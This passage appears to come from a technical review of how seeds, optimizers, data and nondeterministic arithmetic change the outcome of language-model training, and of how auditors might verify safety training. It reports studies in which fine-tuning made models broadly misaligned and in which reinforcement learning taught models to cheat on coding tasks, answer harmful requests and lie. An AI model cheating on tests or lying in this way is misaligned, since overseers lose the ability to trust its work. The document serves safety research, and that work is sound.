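| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models became misaligned consistently.

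A significant result with one seed and not the other does not prove that the seeds differ. For Llama-3.1-70B, the second seed's effect was significant at the 0.001 level, which implies a standard error below about 0.63. The first seed's effect was not significant at the 0.05 level, which implies a standard error above about 0.51. If both estimates were equally precise, the gap of 1.07 between them was only 1.2 to 1.5 times its own standard error, so chance could explain it. The second seed did produce the larger effect in all five models. Its data order may have been worse for every model, but if the seed made no difference and the models varied independently, all five would still differ in the same direction one time in 16.

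Better evidence of a seed effect comes from when misalignment appeared during training. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout the 40 training steps to find the last one before misalignment became significant. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose to stop at step 24 based on the first run and then retrained with the second seed would have stopped 12 steps too late.

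They did the same for truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions:

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | first | 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 3 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | first | 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 32 | 93.2% |

With one seed, each model learned the task before it became less truthful, so stopping early preserved both skill and truthfulness, but with the other seed it did not preserve both. The stopping points depend on significance tests, so a chance result at one checkpoint could move them. But in the failed DeepSeek run, coding skill and untruthfulness rose together throughout training, with a correlation of 0.89, so a single unlucky test probably does not explain the failure. The evidence covers only two seeds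 and two models, but it looks like path dependence in the strict sense, because the recipe was the same and only the order of learning changed.

### Changing the optimizer

Changing the optimizer has a larger effect. The main experiment in *Evil Spectra* (Leask, McKinney et al., 2026) combined four sizes of Qwen3 model, four optimizers, two batch sizes and four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The misalignment rate varied sevenfold between optimizers. It was lowest with Muon and highest with Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradients only to choose the direction.

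Lower training loss went with more misalignment, but the optimizers still differed substantially in misalignment at the same loss. The differences between them are therefore probably not just due to some optimizers learning the harmful data better. Learning rate and batch size seemed to matter only through the final loss.

The proposed cause lies in the shape of the weight update. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms:

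ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern v in its input and adds one pattern u to the output with strength σ, its singular value. If the singular values are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the first term makes up 81/84, or 96%, of the squared size of the change. If all four are equal, each term makes up 25%. Muon makes the singular values of every update nearly equal, and the finished adapters it trained also had nearly equal singular values. Adam and Lion concentrated the change in a few terms.

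Earlier research suggests that broad misalignment is an easy solution that needs only a few directions, perhaps because a single shift toward harmful answers improves the fit to all the training examples. If so, an optimizer that concentrates its updates in a few directions would be more likely to find it.

To test the idea, the team added a penalty that favored flatter spectra. This restored much of the alignment lost with Adam and Lion, with almost no increase in training loss. With Adam and insecure code, it removed the misalignment completely. The experiment is good evidence that concentration is part of the cause, because the optimizer stayed the same and only the spectrum changed. But Lion with the penalty still produced much less aligned models than Muon. Plain mini-batch gradient descent did not fit the explanation. It had the most concentrated spectrum, yet the penalty made its models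 worse. Its runs also ended with far higher losses, which makes them hard to compare with the rest.

None of this is a seed effect, because the optimizer is part of the training recipe. Jason's summary doesn't report the spread between seeds, so it doesn't show how much two runs with the same optimizer would differ. But each optimizer ran in 32 combinations of model size, dataset and batch size, and random differences between runs should largely average out over that many, so the sevenfold difference is probably real.

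Choosing Muon for safety could have a drawback, because Qu and colleagues found that fully fine-tuning a model with Muon after pretraining it with Adam disrupts some of what the model has learned. Training only LoRA adapters, as the optimizer study did, reduces this problem.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment, with consistent effects only above 200 billion weights. The optimizer study found roughly the same rate of misalignment in all models above 1 billion weights. If misalignment depends strongly on the final loss, differences in how far each team trained its models could explain the conflict. Training strength had a large effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, where cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and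 kept 97.7% of the coding skill.

### A search for better solutions at the same loss

If training is path-dependent, a different route through the same data might produce a model that learns the narrow task but otherwise stays aligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a route by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others raised it again several times, which could in principle push the weights from one valley of the loss into another.

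Runs with lower training loss were usually worse aligned. The team therefore looked for exceptions, pairs of runs in which the one with lower loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest such alignment advantage on a 100-point scale. It was 14.4 points on 24 harmful prompts, 4.1 on 100, and 1.5 on all 320. On 200 ordinary user questions it was 4.1. The largest of many noisy differences is likely to be big when each score is based on a few questions, and on the harmful prompts it mostly disappeared with more data.

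Training loss predicted alignment well across the schedules, with a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 prompts. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that generalize equally badly. Either way, the result is evidence against path dependence, at least for one model, one dataset and changes to the schedule. It does not contradict the optimizer study, because a schedule changes how far and how fast training moves, while an optimizer also changes the direction of each step.

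### What the data and the starting model already determine

Much of the pattern of misalignment can be predicted before fine-tuning begins. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

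This supports the view that the recipe determines the outcome, but the seed could still matter. Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation, which hides differences between individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues predicted alignment scores for single prompts from activations before fine-tuning, and their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variance. A correlation across prompts also doesn't measure how misaligned a model is overall, so models trained with two different seeds could show the same pattern across prompts but different overall rates of misalignment.

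Small choices about the data can matter a lot. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, the code version produced about half as much misalignment on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spreads more easily to prompts that ask for the same kind of task as the training data, such as advice or a summary, than to prompts on the same topic.

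An overlooked property of the data can also look like path dependence. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice restored alignment within about 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect, as if the model's history had made it resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, which suggests that the apparent resistance came mostly from the difference in length.

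### Reward models

The model that scores answers in preference optimization is called a reward model, and variation between reward models can pass into the behavior they help to train. In the usual method, the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Only the difference matters, so two reward models can give very different scores and still agree on every comparison.

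In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually thorough test of how seeds affect reward models. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On data like their training data, the models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

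In *Helping or Herding?*, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 answers, both on summaries and on helpful dialogue. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and Chang and colleagues later found the same pattern for refusals. The paper attributes the reward models' disagreement to underspecification.

Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse. As a language model trained against one reward model, its answers moved away from the data on which all the reward models agreed, and the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank those answers. The finished model was therefore tuned to the errors of the reward model it was trained against. Combining five reward models reduced the problem, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but it didn't help with errors that all five shared.

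Fine-tuning alone can also produce variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data on one frozen language model, so only the small scoring layer could differ. The median variance of their scores for the same answer was above 3, a standard deviation of at least 1.7. The differences between answers' scores also varied, so the variation is not explained by shifts in a model's whole scale, which would be harmless. By the formula above, an increase of 1.7 in the difference between two scores raises a 50% preference to 85%.

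Values can also come from the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that reward models inherit value biases from the language models they start from.

### Training on opinions

The most systematic test of seeds in value training used survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans gave different majority answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on 11 mixtures of the two parties' answers, from all Republican to all Democratic. They measured the share of a model's answers that matched the Democratic majority, out of all those that matched either party. The seed controlled the data order, the adapter's starting weights and the sampling during reinforcement learning with GRPO. With three seeds, the standard deviation of this share, pooled over the mixtures, was:

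| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The test had about 100 questions, so a standard deviation of 0.012 corresponds to about one changed answer and 0.064 to about six. Changing the training mixture had a much larger effect, moving Llama's score from 0.00 to 0.99 with supervised fine-tuning alone. But the seed can still determine which way a model leans after training on a balanced mixture. At a standard deviation of 0.064, two runs would typically differ by about 0.09, so one could lean slightly Republican and the other slightly Democratic.

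DPO after supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread in all three models. GRPO increased it in two, possibly because the models trained on their own randomly sampled answers. The order of the stages also mattered, but not in a consistent direction.

Earlier training affected the models' preferences much more than the seed did. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data erased a model's existing lean, while DPO on the same data left it almost unchanged. Preferences that had changed during training could also be less stable than those that had not. Liu and colleagues tried to reverse the models' preferences with two methods that alter the weights. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the two methods had flip rates of 3% and 20% when later stages had preserved the model's first clear preference, and 32% and 55% when they had changed it. Developers can control this path dependence across training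 stages.

However, these experiments may provide little evidence about deeper values. When the team reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. The models had partly learned to favor certain option numbers instead of certain opinions.

### Reinforcement learning and constitutions

Three seeds are enough to confirm a large difference between recipes but not a small one. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated one GRPO recipe with three seeds on school math problems. Accuracy was 66.0%, 65.2% and 62.7%, a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The limited number of test questions could account for up to 1.3 points of that deviation. The worst seed's F1 score was 0.771, far above the 0.609 of the simplest set of rewards. But the recipe's F1 lead over the next-best recipe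 was only 0.006, and one seed scored below that recipe.

The spread is hard to estimate from so few runs. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation after three runs extends from about half to about six times the measured value. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If one run in ten produced a badly misaligned model, a set of three runs would include no such model 73% of the time.

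Research on constitutions, which are documents describing how a model should behave, has even fewer repeats of the most important stage. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm. One gave no reasons for the rules, one said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules, and repeated this second stage several times.

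One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests in a test, compared with 60% for the models trained on constitutions. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. In another experiment, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the results for the two constitutions tested differed no more than repeated runs did. However, training on the harmful requests made the original model lie more on a benchmark, while it barely raised the rate of lying in the models trained on constitutions.

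The comparison with the original model is fairly secure because it pools models from separate constitution-training runs. The comparison between constitutions is much weaker because each went through constitution training only once, as Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the later stage shows how much that stage varies, but all the repeats for a given constitution start from the same model and inherit whatever was unusual about it. A lucky run could make a worse constitution look equal to a better one, so testing the finding that the reasons made little difference would require repeating the constitution training itself.

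## Can training be made repeatable?

A training run repeats exactly if every sum in it rounds the same way each time. By late 2026, several teams had built software that does this for large language models, in some cases with almost no loss of speed. But making runs with different seeds alike takes other methods, and there is much less evidence that they work.

### Why the order of additions changes

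Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding after each addition removes the 0.4. If two processors share the work, one computes 100 + 0.4 = 100 and the other computes 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Their total, 100.8, rounds to 101. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps eight significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits. The hardware often adds at higher precision and rounds afterward, but the order can still change the result.

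How a GPU splits a sum depends partly on the batch size. A server batches many users' requests together, and a large batch contains enough separate sums to keep all the cores busy. With a small batch, the software may split each long sum among several cores. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism when models generate text.

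In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how server load affects the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The model answered 1,319 school math problems with greedy decoding at three levels of load. Its wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33.

The batch also affects which kernel the software uses. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Different kernels can compute the same sum but round it differently, and the source code doesn't show which ones agree. In one test by Xin and colleagues, two settings of an attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 token probabilities, but in another, 18 settings of the kernel for the expert layers agreed bit for bit.

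The number of processors matters too, because large models spread each weight matrix W over several GPUs. If each GPU holds some rows of W and the matching part of the input X, the full product is

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + …

with one term per GPU. Moving from two GPUs to four changes how the numbers are grouped, even if every kernel is deterministic.

### Kernels that keep the order fixed

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the rest of the batch. The simplest approach is never to split a sum, but this leaves many cores idle when the batch is small. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have deterministic modes that use one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings.

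Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels but prevents the batch from influencing the choice among them:

1. Engineers write the rules for choosing kernels as a small program, and Detent traces how each value in it depends on the batch.
2. Detent finds the smallest set of values that blocks every path from the batch to the choice. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine values are enough.
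3. It tests which constants give the best speed for the expected traffic, then holds the values at those constants.

The system's speed depends on choosing its constants to suit the workload. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, constants chosen for short chats made the system up to 4.17 times slower on long documents than constants chosen for long documents.

Detent guarantees identical output only for a fixed number of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, removed this restriction with tree-based kernels. For eight partial sums, the kernels always use the grouping

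((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can compute half each, or four can compute one pair each. The grouping is the same in every case, so the rounding is too.

The team ran Qwen3-8B on competition math problems under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With ordinary kernels, each problem produced 12 different outputs. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to an average of 7.87, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one. Together they increased latency by 22% to 63%, although the team had not yet optimized them for speed.

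New kernels can make results depend on the batch again. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 kernels that AI agents had written for batch operations and found that 19 gave different results for the same input depending on the batch. When they added automatic checks to the agents' work, the share of new kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed advantage.

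### Deterministic training

Batch-invariant kernels are not enough to make training repeatable, because some gradient kernels compute shared totals that still depend on the order in which the cores finish.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels designed to produce bit-for-bit identical results across pretraining, post-training and text generation. For attention gradients, each group of cores adds to its own storage area, and the areas are then combined in a fixed order. When a small matrix multiplication has to be split, one kernel stores the parts separately and a second adds them in order. For text generation, DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels, one that keeps a sequence on a single group of cores and one that spreads it over several, and designed both to add in the same order. The company calls the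 loss of speed minimal.

DeepSeek says deterministic training lets engineers repeat a run when the loss suddenly spikes and look for the numerical cause. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, also uses bitwise comparison to debug large training runs, because differences in loss or gradient size are too noisy to show where a fault began. Developers therefore have reasons unrelated to safety to adopt deterministic training.

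Getting the same bits on different types of chip takes more computing time. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose every training step gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, so that outsiders can replay the training and check it. Its main matrix multiplications ran several times slower than the standard version.

### Two engines in reinforcement learning

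In reinforcement learning, two programs calculate the probability of every token in the model's answers. The generation engine uses the probability to choose the token, and the trainer recalculates it to compute the gradient. The two programs typically use different kernels, batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, so their probabilities can differ even when the weights are identical. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* that the probabilities differed for 88.2% of tokens in an ordinary run with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

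For each token, the mismatch is

δ = ln p_trainer − ln p_generator

These differences do not average out to zero, because the generator more often picks tokens that it considers more likely than the trainer does. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The generator gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the trainer gives each 0.5. The average mismatch on sampled tokens is then

0.6 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.02

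Over 100 such tokens it adds up to about −2, so the trainer assigns a typical answer about one-seventh the probability that the generator does. Real mismatches are usually much smaller, but answers can run to thousands of tokens.

The mismatch is also large compared with the effect of one training step. When Zhu and colleagues compared tokens of similar uncertainty, the median mismatch was 65% to 96% as large as the median change from one weight update.

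Making the training and generation engines almost agree doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues changed one number in the input to the model's first layer by a single rounding unit. On later tokens, the average difference in log-probability reached 69% to 91% of the ordinary mismatch between the two engines. The change spread through attention and the choice of experts.

Their system, Unimatch, makes the order of additions irrelevant rather than enforcing one order. Where possible, each GPU computes complete sums, so the GPUs exchange finished sums that don't need to be added together. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts the numbers to integers on a common scale. In the three-digit example, multiplying by ten gives 1000, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 1012 in any order. A training step with Unimatch took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual.

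Several teams have compared ordinary runs with runs in which the trainer and generator matched bit for bit. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes one such comparison, and the other three come from the teams behind Unimatch, Detent and the tree-based kernels. AIME is a math competition:

| Comparison | Model | Measure | Ordinary run | Matched run |
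|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME accuracy after 300 steps | 2.2% | 36.7% |
| *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME reward | 0.067 | 0.534 |
| Xin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | training reward | 0.436 | 0.843 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | accuracy on school math | 60% | 73% |

The first three ordinary runs improved and then lost much of what they had gained. In the run by Xin and colleagues, for example, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, while the matched run stayed stable. The ordinary run by Zhang and colleagues did not collapse but learned less. Zhu and colleagues ran each setup only once, so a single pair of runs could be misleading. But the matched run did better in all four comparisons, on models of different sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

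Other remedies don't require an exact match. Zhu and colleagues also resumed the ordinary run from step 200, before it collapsed, using several corrections to the training algorithm together. The resumed run reached 35.8% on AIME, but each step took 35% to 47% longer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes lowering the learning rate as training proceeds, because a smaller rate limits the damage from noisy gradients.

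*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even with identical kernels, a mismatch arises when some answers come from an older checkpoint. This happens because developers often let the generator continue while the trainer updates the weights, to keep all the GPUs busy. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mismatch from rounding stays roughly constant during training, while the mismatch from old checkpoints can feed back into later updates.

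A run may not be repeatable even if its two engines match. Unimatch guarantees identical probabilities, but some of its gradients depend on how the trainer divides the work among GPUs. Repeating a whole run also requires deterministic gradients and a fixed sampling seed. With fixed seeds, Xin and colleagues regenerated all 512 sampled answers bit for bit in different batches. The settings in vLLM's *Reproducibility* combine deterministic generation with deterministic training so that developers can repeat a reinforcement learning experiment exactly.

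### What a repeatable run leaves open

Deterministic training makes the result for one seed repeatable, but the result for another seed may be very different. With deterministic kernels, repeating any one of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs would give the same score, but scores on sentences with two people swapped would still vary widely from run to run.

Small changes to the training recipe can also lead to a different model. Kwok and colleagues used deterministic arithmetic, and changing one weight at the start of training still produced a different network. Removing one training example would usually change the gradient by much more than rounding does, so a developer who corrects a few examples and retrains could get a noticeably different model.

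A new type of chip can also change the result. Unimatch requires GPUs that return the same bits for every instruction, and Detent's guarantee covers only one combination of model, hardware, software and settings. Hatta lists compilers, drivers and the connections between processors among the things that determine a model's weights. A developer who wants to repeat a run years later would have to preserve all of these, or use arithmetic that gives the same result on different hardware, as *OPEN-1B* does.

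Determinism is still useful for studying variation. Without it, when researchers change one example or one weight, the rounding changes too, and they can't tell which change caused the difference in results. Determinism would also let them run the single-change test for chaos on language models.

### Averaging weights or outputs

One way to make runs more alike is to average the weights from several points in the same run. This cancels swings across a valley in the loss, but it cannot help if two runs end in different valleys. Averaging weights across such runs can make the model worse, because the average can land on the loss barrier between the valleys.

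Averaging outputs works even when the models lie in different valleys. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and there are only two possible answers. Two runs then disagree 18% of the time, but two groups of five runs, each deciding by majority vote, disagree only 1.7% of the time. Voting doesn't help on questions that split runs evenly, which are the ones where runs disagree most. Two groups disagree on those half the time, just as two single runs do. Voting also requires training and running five models.

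Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, tested these methods on nine chemistry datasets. They trained small networks to classify molecules and materials, using a new random sample of the training data for each network. The accuracy of two such networks differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but their predictions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples.

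| Method | Training compute | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weights from the second half of one run | about 1× | no consistent reduction |
| Average the outputs of five networks trained on the same sample | 5× | no consistent reduction |
| Average the outputs of five networks trained on different samples | 5× | 40% to 54% lower |

The last method did not reduce accuracy. Across the datasets, the first two methods, together with a dropout-based method, had effects ranging from 22.3% less churn to 12.5% more.

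Despite the second result, averaging over seeds is still useful to a developer who wants answers to survive a change of seed. The five networks in each group had different seeds but the same data, so averaging could cancel only the differences caused by the seed. Each group was trained on a different sample, so the differences caused by the data remained when the groups were compared. A developer who expects the data to change should average over samples of the data.

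### Training models to agree

Codistillation trains two models at the same time and penalizes them for disagreeing. The combined loss is

L = L_A + L_B + λD

where L_A and L_B are the two models' ordinary losses, D measures how far apart their predictions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Prastalo and Jablonka used the symmetric KL divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

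D = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.27. D is zero when both models give the same probabilities.

Prastalo and Jablonka describe two earlier versions. In 2018, Anil and colleagues gave the two models separate parts of the data, mainly to speed up training on many machines. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues gave both models all the data to reduce the variation caused by initial weights, data order and hardware. Prastalo and Jablonka's version gives each model a different random sample of the data, and the two samples share about 40% of the examples.

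Two models that agree with each other could still disagree with the next pair, so the important comparison is between pairs trained separately. With the same training compute, churn between such pairs was typically 45% lower than when Prastalo and Jablonka averaged two networks without the penalty. On the dataset they used to choose the penalty strength λ, churn fell from 16.1% for single networks to 5.7%. They chose the strongest penalty that kept accuracy there within two percentage points of a single network's, so the method may reduce accuracy slightly.

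These networks had two hidden layers and at most 4,658 training examples. Training two language models together would take roughly twice the compute of training one, and these results don't show how much churn it would remove.

### Smoother activations and lower learning rates

A tiny change in the weights can move a neuron's input across the kink in ReLU and abruptly change its gradient. Liu and Li found signs of this in one image network. A smooth activation function might reduce the effect, but it would not guarantee stability, because Ly and Gong found riddled basins in a four-weight network that used tanh, which is smooth.

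A much lower learning rate nearly eliminated churn in Ly and Gong's BERT experiment, but the model trained less well. A slower warmup, which helped in Kwok and colleagues' image networks, lowers the rate only at the start of training. Decaying the rate at the end shrinks the last oscillations, but it can't reunite runs that have already settled in different valleys of the loss.

### Effects on safety behavior

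None of these experiments measured whether repeated runs refuse the same requests. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the closest test on alignment, in which they combined five reward models, but they did not measure whether this made repeated runs behave more alike.

Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such methods would matter most during pretraining. Models from the same pretraining run already refused nearly the same prompts after safety training with different seeds, so agreement training during post-training could improve little. The larger differences came from pretraining, but training a second model would be most expensive at that stage.

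Codistillation also trains models to agree only on the inputs it uses, and jailbreaks often look unlike ordinary training data. Developers could test adding jailbreak prompts to the inputs used for the agreement penalty. These prompts wouldn't need labels, because the penalty doesn't require correct answers. But two models can agree by both complying, so they would still need the ordinary safety loss to learn to refuse. If both models had the same weaknesses, replacing one with the other wouldn't stop the jailbreaks that exploit them.

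## Can an outsider check that safety training was done as claimed?

An auditor with only the finished weights can test how a model behaves, but the weights contain no list of the data used to train the model. A developer who claims to have carried out a particular course of safety training may have skipped part of it or added undisclosed data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a developer's own account of the data could be false.

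Competition makes it harder to take a company's word that it did the safety training it claims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists safety fine-tuning among the requirements a government might want to enforce. Such training can be expensive, and a company may be more willing to pay for it if it can confirm that its competitors are paying too.

### The training transcript

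Both proposals have the developer keep a training transcript, which has three parts:

T = {D, M, W}

D is the training data in the order the model saw it. M is everything else needed to repeat the run, such as the code, settings and seed. W is a series of checkpoints saved during training.

Each checkpoint has to contain more than the weights, because a repeated run could otherwise take a different path even when it starts from the right weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves Adam's running averages, the position in the learning rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the data.

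An auditor could in principle use the transcript to repeat the whole run. But Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this for every model would need as much compute as all the developers combined. The result might also be useless, because a mismatch would not show that the developer had lied. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run from the same seed, the final weights had little resemblance to the original's.

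### Replaying short segments

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a check called proof of learning, which takes less computation. The auditor picks two neighboring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the data listed for the steps between them, and compares the result with the later one.

Rounding errors grow less over short segments. In the earlier example, a difference of 10⁻⁷ that grew by about 1% per step took about 1,380 steps to reach 0.1. After 100 steps, it is below 3 × 10⁻⁷. Even if rounding adds a new difference of the same size at every step, the total after 100 steps is only about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Over 100,000 steps, the two runs would have diverged from each other long before the end. Replaying 1,000 segments of 100 steps covers the same training, but each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, so errors do not carry over from one segment to the next.

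The faster differences grow, the shorter a segment has to be. Even 100 steps may be too long early in training, when the MNIST networks and Chang and colleagues' same-seed runs separated quickly.

The auditor saves compute by replaying only some of the segments, so the developer must not know in advance which ones. Before the auditor chooses, the developer hands over a cryptographic hash of each record, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with a different file. The developer then can't change the transcript without being caught, and the auditor can pick segments at random.

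If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate a chance of 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. Replay improves these odds, because reaching a chosen step means repeating the steps since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every five steps, the 23% rises to 55% in their example. But random checks remain weak against a single altered segment. To find it with 90% probability, the auditor would have to replay 90% of the segments.

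### How much difference to tolerate

If the replay and the original differ through rounding, the auditor has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Choi and colleagues use a measure from earlier work:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The recorded checkpoints are Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and the replay ends at Ŵᵢ. The denominator is the average distance the two runs moved. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. A segment passes if its error is below a tolerance ε.

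The tolerance has to be loose enough that honest developers don't fail because of rounding, but tight enough to reject false transcripts. There may be no single value that does both, because how much honest runs vary depends on the hardware, the learning rate and the stage of training.

Even a small tolerance can allow a large total change. Suppose a run has 400 segments that each move the weights by one unit, and the tolerance ε is 0.05. Accidental errors in unrelated directions would typically add up to about 0.05 × √400 = 1 unit. Errors that all pointed the same way could add up to 20 units if later training did not undo them, and every segment would still pass. Xia and colleagues therefore require the bits to match exactly.

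Researchers have shown that early proof-of-learning schemes can be forged. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes this partly to errors from nondeterminism. Verifying safety training is also harder than settling who owns a model, which is what these schemes were designed to do. To settle ownership, they only had to stop a thief who uses less compute than the original training took. A developer hiding a violation knows the true transcript and, as Shavit points out, may be willing to use more compute than the original run.

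### Looking for traces of the data

Some checks need no retraining. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly remembers the examples it has just seen. They measure this for an example d as

memorization = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, memorization of the data from a training segment was highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after that segment, and then faded. Checkpoints that did not come from training on the listed data lacked this pattern. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to the largest size tested, 1 billion weights. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Post-training also uses low learning rates, so a test based on this pattern might work less well there.

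The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer left out. For each example, the auditor measures how much memorization rose during the segment. By definition, 10% of held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth of the held-out scores. If 2% of the supposed training examples score that low, at most about 0.02/0.10 = 20% of them were missing from training. The auditor can then use replay, which takes more compute, on segments with a high limit.

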